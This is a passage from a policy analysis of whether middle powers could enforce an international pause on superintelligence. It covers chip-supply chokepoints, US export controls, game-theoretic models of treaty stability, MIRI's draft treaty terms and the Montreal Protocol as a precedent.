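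The researchers admit that the plan depends on timing. Diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if the coalition formed early. But a superpower that believed superintelligence was close and would bring it total victory might accept enormous temporary losses. Even complete isolation could then fail, leaving the coalition with only more extreme measures. Sanctions are therefore weakest when members most need them, so the early supply of chips matters more than later penalties. The Persuasion essay *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, which also relies on export controls and sanctions to deter outsiders, concedes that Washington has minimal appetite for international cooperation.

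### Who makes what

The chip industry has many points where a few firms could hold up everyone else. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points where one region has over 65 percent of the world market. The table shows the main ones for AI chips.

| Place | Main holdings |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | Nearly all advanced AI processors (TSMC) |
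| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung) |
| Netherlands | All extreme ultraviolet machines and most immersion machines (ASML) |
| Germany | Mirrors (Zeiss) and lasers (Trumpf) for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Japan | Ultra-pure materials, chipmaking tools (Tokyo Electron), the only rival immersion machines (Nikon) |
| United States | Most AI chip design (Nvidia, AMD), much of the design software (Synopsys), chipmaking tools (Applied Materials, Lam Research), memory (Micron), TSMC's Arizona plants |
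| China | Almost 90 percent of rare-earth refining, and a large part of chip packaging and testing |

Taiwan and South Korea could cut off supply fastest. If TSMC stopped making AI processors, or the Korean firms stopped shipping memory, American companies would run short within months. A Dutch refusal to sell chipmaking machines would take longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has. TSMC is ASML's largest customer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, so a sales ban aimed at the United States would have little effect unless it covered Taiwan or Taiwan cooperated.

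ASML could act sooner by withholding maintenance, since only it has the necessary tools and proprietary knowledge, according to Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that if the company stopped servicing machines in China, it would no longer know where they were or what they were making. It would lose the same information in the United States, where a coalition would want to know how many chips the factories were producing.

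The US government could try to keep domestic chip factories running without ASML's consent. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. This would be easier in the United States, because ASML does some of its research and makes some of its most difficult parts there. TSMC's Arizona plants would therefore probably keep working for a while. The supply of memory would be harder to maintain, because Micron has large factories in Japan and Taiwan.

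Replacing the whole supply chain would take much longer. The middle-power plan predicts that superpowers would build their own within a few years. China has been without extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019 and still can't make them, though the United States would start with far more of the technology. A coalition would probably have at least one or two years before American production recovered.

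### A supply cut freezes compute

Chips already in the United States would keep running after a supply cut. If American compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold each year, a complete cut would leave the country with 40 percent (1/2.5) of the compute it would have had after one year, and 16 percent (1/2.5²) after two.

Chips also wear out, so the American stock would eventually shrink. MIRI relies partly on this to argue that a pause can work before every country joins, but it assumes that the United States and China have both joined. The next table sets American compute at 100 on the day of the cut. The last column assumes that every chip lasts exactly four years, a typical lifespan, and that the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year.

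| Years after the cut | Without a cut | With a cut, if no chip fails | With a cut, if chips last four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 96 |
| 2 | 625 | 100 | 86 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 100 | 62 |
| 4 | 3,906 | 100 | 0 |

Wear disables few chips in the first two years, because most of them are new, but many more in the third and fourth, by which time American factories might have recovered. Real chips would not all fail on the same day, and owners could make them last longer by running them less hard.

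The United States could soften the cut by putting its many uninstalled chips to use. If as large a share were idle as at the end of 2025, installing them could increase working compute by a quarter to two-thirds. The Arizona plants would help less. If American factories could supply a tenth of the chips the country would otherwise have bought in the first year, it would end the year with 46 percent of its expected compute instead of 40 percent.

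The US government could gain more by moving chips from other work to AI research. If the five largest developers all split their compute as OpenAI does, developing models uses less than a quarter of the world's working compute. The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's working compute, so the government could in principle roughly triple the amount available for development by taking chips from advertising, social media and chatbots. That would be a larger increase than a year of growth at the recent rate. But it would be very unpopular with the companies and their customers, and in practice the government would probably get only part of that increase.

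Algorithms would keep improving too. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year while hardware grows 2.5-fold, developers' effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. With frozen hardware, it would grow threefold. Measured in doublings, that is about 55 percent of the usual pace, so two years under a cut would bring roughly the progress of 13 ordinary months. The true figure may be lower, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A supply cut would slow American developers, but a coalition that wanted them to stop would still have to persuade them.

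### How American rules reach foreign factories

The United States has two main legal tools for controlling goods made abroad. The de minimis rule requires an American export license for a foreign product if American parts make up more than a set share of it. For some goods the government has reduced that share to zero, so any American part is enough. The foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

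These rules are powerful because nearly the whole industry uses American technology. ASML makes its extreme ultraviolet machines under a license from the US Department of Energy. Their light sources come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, and some of its inspection tools come from San Jose. TSMC uses American design software and tools, and most of the AI chips it makes are American designs.

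Neither rule can force a company to make a sale. American law could keep ASML from shipping a machine to Shanghai, but it would not require ASML to ship one to Arizona. To punish a refusal, Washington would have to withhold parts and software, impose tariffs, or threaten something outside the chip trade. A country that wanted to pause AI would care little about losing AI chips, but losing American software and tools would matter a great deal because they are also used to make chips for phones and cars.

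Washington has become more willing to use such pressure on allies. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would give the Netherlands, Japan and others 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the US government could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. If negotiations then failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026).

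The Dutch government has lobbied hard against the bill. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that he wanted to make sure it did not pass. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". In early December Congress had yet to decide whether to add the bill to the annual defense act. The Dutch have spent most of their effort on keeping the right to sell to China, and this does not show that they would refuse to sell to the United States.

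### What the Dutch negotiations showed

The best test of a single supplier's leverage is the 2022 to 2024 talks in which the United States persuaded the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's immersion machines to China. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former head of policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch any influence over American decisions. Dylan chose the case because ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as any middle power could hope to control.

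Some evidence suggests that allied export controls depended on the United States. It acted first, restricting 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment in October 2022 at a cost to American firms such as Lam Research. A senior official publicly called this a "down payment" to win over allies. The Dutch were slow to carry out the export-control deal of early 2023 and then licensed shipments until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. When the United States claimed authority over older Dutch machines in October 2023, the Dutch government could tell China that it had no choice but to comply.

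Dylan finds a simpler explanation for most of this. The United States would not have imposed the 2022 controls unless it had expected them to hurt Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the licenses soon after American officials learned of them. The foreign direct product rule was available throughout, and one former American official called it a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back from using it mainly because it valued its alliances. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

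The interviews are good evidence of what American officials were thinking, though those officials may prefer to remember that they had more leverage than the Dutch. The Dutch never threatened to cut off the United States, so the case can't show how American officials would have reacted to a real threat. It does suggest that Dutch control of ASML was not enough to make them worry about one.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it meets three conditions:

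- It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- It can withstand retaliation for long enough, including retaliation outside the chip industry.

### Whether several suppliers would do better

Dylan did not study combinations of suppliers, but the three conditions suggest that acting together would help most by limiting substitutes. If the Dutch acted alone, chipmakers could keep using their existing machines and buy some immersion machines from Nikon. If Taiwan, South Korea and Japan joined, American companies would lose most of their processors, memory and materials at once.

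Refusing to sell frontier AI chips to the United States would also cost members of a pause little extra, because they would already have agreed to stop making them, while the American AI industry would stop growing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). But the United States could retaliate against the rest of the suppliers' business, including ordinary memory and phone processors.

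The hardest condition for a coalition to meet would be withstanding retaliation, because its members all rely on the United States for protection. Taiwan buys American arms to deter China, South Korea and Japan host American troops, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. For each of them, losing that protection could be worse than losing the chip trade. The threat would be weaker in Europe if governments there already doubted American protection. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that the United States appears accommodating toward it. A European government might respond by drawing closer to Washington, or it might conclude that it had less to lose.

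The United States has also brought most of these countries into Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on the chip supply chain. The group now includes Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain, with Taiwan as a guest. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks the United States is using it to separate allies, who get priority in a crisis, from customers, who can buy chips on American terms. A country that joined a coalition against American AI development would risk its place among the allies.

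Washington could undermine the coalition without taking on every member, for example by offering Japan a trade deal, threatening South Korea with tariffs, and leaving the others to decide whether to carry on. The president already uses tariffs on chips. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the 25 percent duty on H200s bound for China also applies to some advanced chips for customers in any foreign country. The middle-power plan proposes heavy penalties for members that defect, but by its own account it would work only if governments were deeply convinced of the danger. Without that conviction, the coalition probably would not survive its first serious threat.

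Many people who worry about the same imbalance recommend cooperating with the United States instead. Forethought, a research organization, expects American companies to develop superintelligence. It advises middle powers to help them, then use the United States' need for their help against China as leverage. Chip-making countries that followed this advice would bargain for a share of the benefits and speed up American development. The choice between the two plans depends largely on how likely a government thinks the United States is to lose control of a superintelligence. A government that considers this unlikely has little reason to risk its alliance.

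### Whether China would help

China could add to the pressure by withholding minerals. It has a large share of mineral refining and a near monopoly on heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which are needed to make strong magnets. Washington has backed down over minerals before, but that was in a trade dispute, and Chinese officials might lift a new ban in exchange for a concession that had nothing to do with a pause.

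The Chinese government would have good reason to support cutting off the United States' chip supply but little reason to pause itself. If China joined the coalition and paused, it would give up its chance to catch up while American chips kept running. If it stayed out and kept building, matching a frozen American stock of roughly 36 million H100-equivalents would take about 22 years at the Chinese output assumed earlier for 2028, but only about two years at the rate in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030.

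The coalition would therefore have to cut off both the United States and China to keep its purpose credible. If it continued to supply China, American officials could fairly describe it as helping a rival, and members' own voters might agree. Cutting off China as well would end any prospect of Chinese support and expose the coalition to retaliation from both countries. The Dutch government is far from taking that step. During his visit to Beijing, Berendsen opposed a bill that would reduce ASML's sales to China.

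Taiwan makes Chinese support even harder to get. The coalition would need TSMC's cooperation more than any other company's, but China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects when Taiwan joins international agreements as a state. Taiwan's government would be reluctant to antagonize the United States on behalf of a coalition that China supported. The members might avoid the question of statehood with a separate arrangement for TSMC, but that would not make Taiwan more secure.

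### A license for every AI chip

The United States could gain more leverage over foreign governments by requiring a license for every AI chip sold abroad. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* reported that the Commerce Department had drafted such a rule. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes how the rule would have worked. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through quickly. Buyers of more would have needed advance approval and might have had to admit American inspectors. A single operator wanting 200,000 or more (roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents) in one country would have had to promise investment in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to give security assurances.

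The government withdrew the draft about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The government's November 2026 rule is narrower. Besides the limits on renting to Chinese companies, it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. Chip factories and packaging companies worldwide also need a license to ship certain advanced chips if the United States has not approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers, among others, can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

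The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to the National Law Review. The government can also add countries to the licensing list, so it could come close to the withdrawn draft without starting again.

Worldwide licensing would give the United States records of who owns large numbers of chips abroad, and perhaps a right to inspect them. Those records would be very useful to a pause that included the United States. If the United States stayed out, it could use the licenses to reward other countries that stayed out and deny chips to those that joined. A member committed to pausing would lose little, because it would not be buying the chips anyway. The threat of losing chips would work better on a country that had joined for access to AI, or that expected the pause to end within a year or two and wanted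 its chips ready by then.

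## Incentives to join, stay out or leave

A country can enjoy much of the safety that a pause brings without pausing itself. The economist Scott Barrett studied how this problem affects environmental treaties, chiefly in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Because no world government can force a state to sign or keep a treaty, a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

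### Why coalitions stay small

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each one that pauses gives up 5 units of benefit but provides 2 units to every country, including itself. A country that pauses alone has a net loss of 3. If all ten pause, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. But a country that drops out while the other nine continue gets 9 × 2 = 18, so it leaves, and the others have the same reason to follow.

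The coalition shrinks until it has three members, who get 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 each. If one of them left, the other two would get −1 each by continuing to pause, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. With four members, any one of them would gain by leaving, because the remaining three would keep pausing and the leaver would get 6 instead of 3. The ten countries together gain 45 out of a possible 150. In Barrett's more general models, voluntary coalitions also tend to stay small in the cases where cooperation would achieve the most.

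Trade penalties can change this. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each broken trading link lowers each side's payoff by 1. The table shows one country's payoff if the others stick to their choices.

| Other countries in the treaty | Join, no penalty | Stay out, no penalty | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
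| 6 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 9 |

Without the ban, a country is always better off staying out. With it, a country is better off joining once seven others have joined, because an outsider then loses more trade than a member does. But a country that joins before then is worse off, so the treaty could also end up with no members.

A minimum-participation clause gets countries past the tipping point, after which joining is better than staying out. If a treaty among ten countries has no effect until eight ratify it, a country can ratify early at no risk. Once the eighth ratifies, the treaty takes effect and the other two do better by joining. The Montreal Protocol on ozone paired such a clause with trade restrictions.

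Pollution cuts help a little whoever makes them, whereas one large country outside a pause could undo everything the members achieved by building a superintelligence. If such a country stays out, every member has a reason to quit. The United States and China control most of the world's AI compute, so neither could expect to free-ride unnoticed. The main obstacle between them is each government's fear that the other will cheat.

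### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The danger of cheating depends on catch-up time, which is how long a trailing country needs to reach the level at which the leader has paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models this for two countries. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already learned. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower approaches the paused leader.

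For this reason a leader's pause can last longer than its lead. Suppose that when the leader stops, the follower's progress from diffusion is *u* times its progress from its own research. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research speed stays constant, the catch-up time divided by the original lead is (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*. When *u* is 3.9, this ratio is about 2, so a leader that is six months ahead can pause for about twelve months before the follower catches up.

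The twelve months are an assumption, however. Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. By this calculation, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured this share directly.

In Gan's model, a country six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. It would need less than six months because it has more compute than the leader had when the leader made the same progress.

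Scher and colleagues expect a lone American pause to gain six months, which is roughly China's lag. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, as their use of distillation suggests, six months is probably too short. Twelve months may be too long, because the follower in Gan's paper does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. China has about 14 percent of American compute by Epoch AI's count of where chips have gone, and about 6 percent by a lower estimate. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so China could research at 25 to 37 percent of the American pace. The closest cases in the paper, at 27 and 42 percent, have catch-up times of 9.1 and 7.6 months. These figures assume that the Chinese government could pool the country's chips.

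All these times would be shorter if the follower found better algorithms first. The estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year is at the low end of the range in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which runs up to sixtyfold.

Gan also simulates how much safety a partner adds. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length to 27 percent. The partner matters because it allows a longer pause, and a two-year joint pause lowers the probability to 7 percent.

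These results depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing top-level AI also ends the danger from the other's program. If the other program runs to completion, the figures are 94 percent for the lone pause and 79 percent for the two-year joint pause. Slowing down alone can also increase the risk. In one simulation, the leader capped its own monthly risk, and the global probability of catastrophe rose from 80 to 97 percent because the follower caught up when both countries' systems were at their most capable.

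### Why the clock runs

Gan then asks whether both countries would agree to pause and keep to it. Each country gets one of the same four possible payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan chose the values that determine the payoffs. A country values survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, and both end up with 1.0.

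Modest monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If inspectors detect cheating before the cheating country has caught up, the other country resumes development and the cheating country gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detecting it in time reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff from complying. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

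Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from the pause (2.5 − 1.0). Monitoring has to be more intensive when there is less time to catch a cheat. At Gan's assumed price, the cost exceeds 1.5 when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

Compute keeps growing while both countries hold their AI at the same level, so a secret program that starts two years into the pause has far more chips than one that starts on the first day.

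| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The limit comes at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

The pause has a limit because compute keeps growing, but the date of that limit depends on the chosen inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can be sustained until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the pause can't begin. If the leader needs two months to restart its own program after a warning, the limit comes earlier, at month 10.9. In the two cases closest to China's, with research at 27 and 42 percent of the leader's pace, it comes at months 8 and 2.5, respectively. With equal compute, no agreement is possible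 at the assumed monitoring cost, though one could start at half that cost. If both countries also promised to do the same amount of safety research, and this was checked along with the pause, the limit would move back to month 25.5.

The catch-up time in Gan's model depends heavily on the assumption that compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI's recent figure of 2.5-fold growth a year means doubling about every nine months, so the catch-up time would shrink more slowly. If the pause also stopped both countries from adding chips, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, because nothing else in the model shortens it.

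In Gan's model, any temporary lead counts as valuable in itself. In the main case, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches top-level AI first after it restarts. A government that cared only about who finishes first would therefore have no reason to cheat. How quickly a cheater could overtake the leader matters only if a country could exploit a short lead, for example militarily.

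Greater fear of AI can also make a pause harder to sustain. When Gan replaces the chosen catastrophe probabilities with those from the simulations, racing becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart if the follower cheats. The leader's threat to restart is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less deadly and restores the threat, but the agreement can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

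### When a pause serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rivals could pause out of self-interest if they feared losing control of a superintelligence badly enough. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1. In the most hostile version, losing to a rival is worth 0. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which lowers both states' payoffs by *C*. The 15 percent is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers.

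Suppose the two states are equally capable and fairly sure what it takes to build a superintelligence. If winning is worth 1 and both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time, but then has a 15 percent chance of losing control. Racing is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*), where *C* is how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. A government would keep to a joint pause if it considered *C* to be more than about 1.6, because racing would then be worth less than 0.5.

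That condition is easy to meet for anyone who thinks losing control could mean extinction. But it only makes a joint pause stable once both states have started it. If *C* is below 1.6, the states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, both a joint pause and a joint race are stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues call this the Trust world. Above about 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did.

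Pausing becomes easier if losing the race still leaves a state with 30 percent of the winner's benefit, or if the states are less certain about what it takes to win. Either change lowers the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. A gap in capability makes it harder to persuade the trailing state to pause, because the further it trails, the more it gains from cutting corners. As the gap widens, its threshold rises toward 4.2 while the leader's falls. If this is right, the Chinese government would need to fear superintelligence more than the American government does before it accepted a joint pause.

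The biggest problem with applying these numbers is that a state that "pauses" in this model still develops AI, but slowly and with full safety, and one of the two states eventually wins. In a real pause, a participating state would have no chance of winning while the pause lasted. The model also has only one round and two players, as the authors acknowledge, and they expect more players to make a joint pause harder.

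Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that fear is rising. This is weak evidence of rising fear among governments, since Trump revoked the order.

### What the proposals do to outsiders and leavers

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, rewards members and penalizes outsiders. Only members could own or run AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members could keep using existing AI in monitored data centers, while outsiders would get no chips or chipmaking equipment. The draft would add economic sanctions where necessary and, as a last resort, let members sabotage or destroy an outsider's AI hardware.

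These terms would probably work against countries that buy their chips from members. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks a few states that refuse to comply might be manageable through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. But the whole regime could become unworkable if those states held enough untracked chips. A government that expects a ban could stockpile chips before it begins, so the longer negotiators discuss a pause in public, the more compute an outsider may have when it starts.

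A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to transfer its larger AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the governing council approved, or permanently disable them. After it left, members could still act against it if it worked toward superintelligence.

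On paper, a country that leaves the pause gives up its chips, but nothing physically forces it to. The United States would have to destroy or export roughly 36 million H100-equivalents. These would cost about $1.1 trillion at the 2025 price of an H100, though newer chips provide the same computing power for less. A government that leaves a pause most likely wants to use its chips, so it has little reason to give them up. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and point out that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Attacking data centers in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so a threat of force against either country is not very credible.

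The notice period might still be useful as a warning. If a state announced its departure and refused to begin the wind-down, the other members would know its intentions and could restart their own programs. The value of the warning depends on catch-up time. Gan estimates that members would have about a year to respond at the start of the pause and less than six months two years into it.

A country that left would also keep the models it had already trained. Barnett explains that no known method can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model. The files for the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and while training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a handful can run it. Taking away the country's large clusters would slow its next model, but it could still run the ones it had.

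In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a more permissive scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and researchers work in the open. The group estimates that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

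Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's example can support. The scenario relies on suppressing algorithmic progress but lets compute grow, and compute growth sets the time limit in Gan's model. One commenter on the launch post preferred tight limits on chip supply with slower but continuing progress in algorithms, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another asked what would keep both governments in the deal if they learned of an algorithm so efficient that either could run a superintelligence in secret. The commenter suggested that each would have to be frightened enough to refrain even if the other cheated. In the moratorium game, that condition requires a *C* of 8.9 instead of 1.6.

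### Chips that need another government's permission

The notes to the MIRI draft describe three stronger deterrents to leaving, none of which the draft adopts. American and Chinese officials could install switches to permanently shut down each other's clusters. New chips could contain locks that open only with the approval of several countries. Or the two powers could build important data centers in other countries, whose governments could seize them if the owner left.

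With locks, the effect of leaving depends on whether each approval covers every machine or only one country's. Under Buterin's scheme, every machine accepts the same signatures, so leaving by itself would neither stop the leaver's machines in normal times nor restart them during a pause. If approvals were specific to each country, the other members could withhold only the leaver's, which would harm it from the first week.

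Giving the United States and China control over each other's chips would make both afraid to join. If China had to approve American chips, an American president would have to trust the Chinese government not to withhold approval during a dispute over Taiwan or trade, and vice versa. A shutdown switch held by a rival would be more dangerous, because a government that planned to leave could shut down the other's clusters first and be the only one with working machines. Requiring several countries to agree before a switch was used, and making shutdowns reversible, would reduce this risk, but would also give a country that wanted to leave more time and more governments to pressure.

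Chip locks are less of a threat to a state that has prepared. It could keep older chips that have no locks, or build its own chip factories, as China is doing. Any state that holds a locked chip can also work indefinitely on defeating its protections. Locks would probably delay a determined great power but not stop it. The delay could be long enough for the other members to restart, unless the leaver began preparing years earlier.

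Data centers abroad would need a host country willing to resist American pressure. The United States has leverage over nearly every country that could host them, and Trump has already ruled out American data centers overseas.

### Entry-into-force thresholds based on compute

The proposed coalition of smaller countries would take effect once its members reached a set share of GDP and population, but their share of the world's AI compute would better measure what the coalition could stop. The table again uses Epoch AI's shares by destination (72 percent for the United States, 10 for China and 18 for other countries) and assumes members can stop 99 percent of their own compute.

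| Share of world compute required | Coalitions that could start | Countries with a veto | Smallest cut at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Most countries other than the two powers, or the United States alone | None | 15% |
| 25% | China with most other countries, or the United States alone | None | 25% |
| 50% | The United States alone | United States | 71% |
| 75% | The United States with China or a few other countries | United States | 74% |
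| 90% | The United States with every other country except China, or both powers with nearly half of the rest | United States | 89% |
| 95% | Both powers with nearly three-quarters of the rest | United States and China | 94% |

By staying out, the United States could block any entry-into-force threshold above 28 percent of compute, while China could block only one above 90 percent. A rule based on compute alone could therefore bind the United States before China had agreed to anything, and an American government would probably refuse to ratify on those terms. The simplest remedy is to require both countries to ratify, in addition to a minimum share of compute.

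A low threshold lets the treaty start soon but leaves its members exposed. At 25 percent, growth in American compute would make up for the cut in about four months. A high threshold protects early signers, as in Barrett's example, but lets small groups hold out for concessions. At 95 percent, any countries that together had more than 5 percent of the world's compute could keep the treaty from starting, and some of them might not mind the delay.

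Governments could also dispute the number. Estimates of China's share run from 5 to 15 percent, so the threshold at which China gains a veto could be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent, and inspectors could not settle this before the treaty was in force. Governments would have to agree in advance whose estimate to use and whether to count chips by location or by owner.

The same clause could work in reverse, ending everyone's obligations if the members' share fell below a set level. Any member large enough to cause this would know that leaving would end the pause, as each of the three members in the small example did, and no government would have to fear being bound by the pause while a rival pulled ahead. With a limit of 75 percent, the regime would survive a Chinese exit, since the remaining members would still have 90 percent, but it would end if the United States left. For it to survive an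 American exit, the limit would have to be below 28 percent, and China and most other countries would have to stay.

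## The ozone and climate treaties: holdouts won over and holdouts that stayed out

Barrett developed his theory largely from two treaties, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, including China and India, which held back at first. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and it has twice left Kyoto's successor, the Paris Agreement.

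### How the Montreal Protocol brought in China and India

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were standard in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam until scientists found that they thin the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* originally required members to cut their use and production of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out and gave developing countries about ten extra years.

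The Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, after meeting its requirement that at least 11 states with two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled ratify it. The early members included the United States, the European Community and Japan, which together used most of the world's CFCs. The coalition already included the leading power, the United States, when it later won over China and India. The protocol is therefore a useful precedent for a pause that starts without China, but a poor one for a pause that starts without the United States.

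China and India used few CFCs in the 1980s, but they had more than a third of the world's people, most of whom did not yet own refrigerators. Growth in the two countries' CFC use could eventually have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere. Both governments argued that rich countries had done the damage and should pay for the more expensive replacements.

Members could put pressure on holdouts through trade. Under the ozone treaty's clause on non-parties (UNEP, *Article 4*), members had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop importing listed products that contained CFCs. From 1993, even developing members could not export CFCs to outsiders. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible, according to a UNEP list of their decisions. For example, a circuit board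 cleaned with a CFC solvent looks the same at customs as one cleaned with something else.

A government that had not joined the ozone treaty could avoid its trade ban by obeying the limits and reporting its data. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognize it as a state, but it followed the rules anyway to protect its exports. A compute pause that needed TSMC's cooperation could offer Taiwan the same exemption.

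In London in June 1990, the members also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. They set its budget for the first three years at $160 million and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

### Trade, money or substitutes

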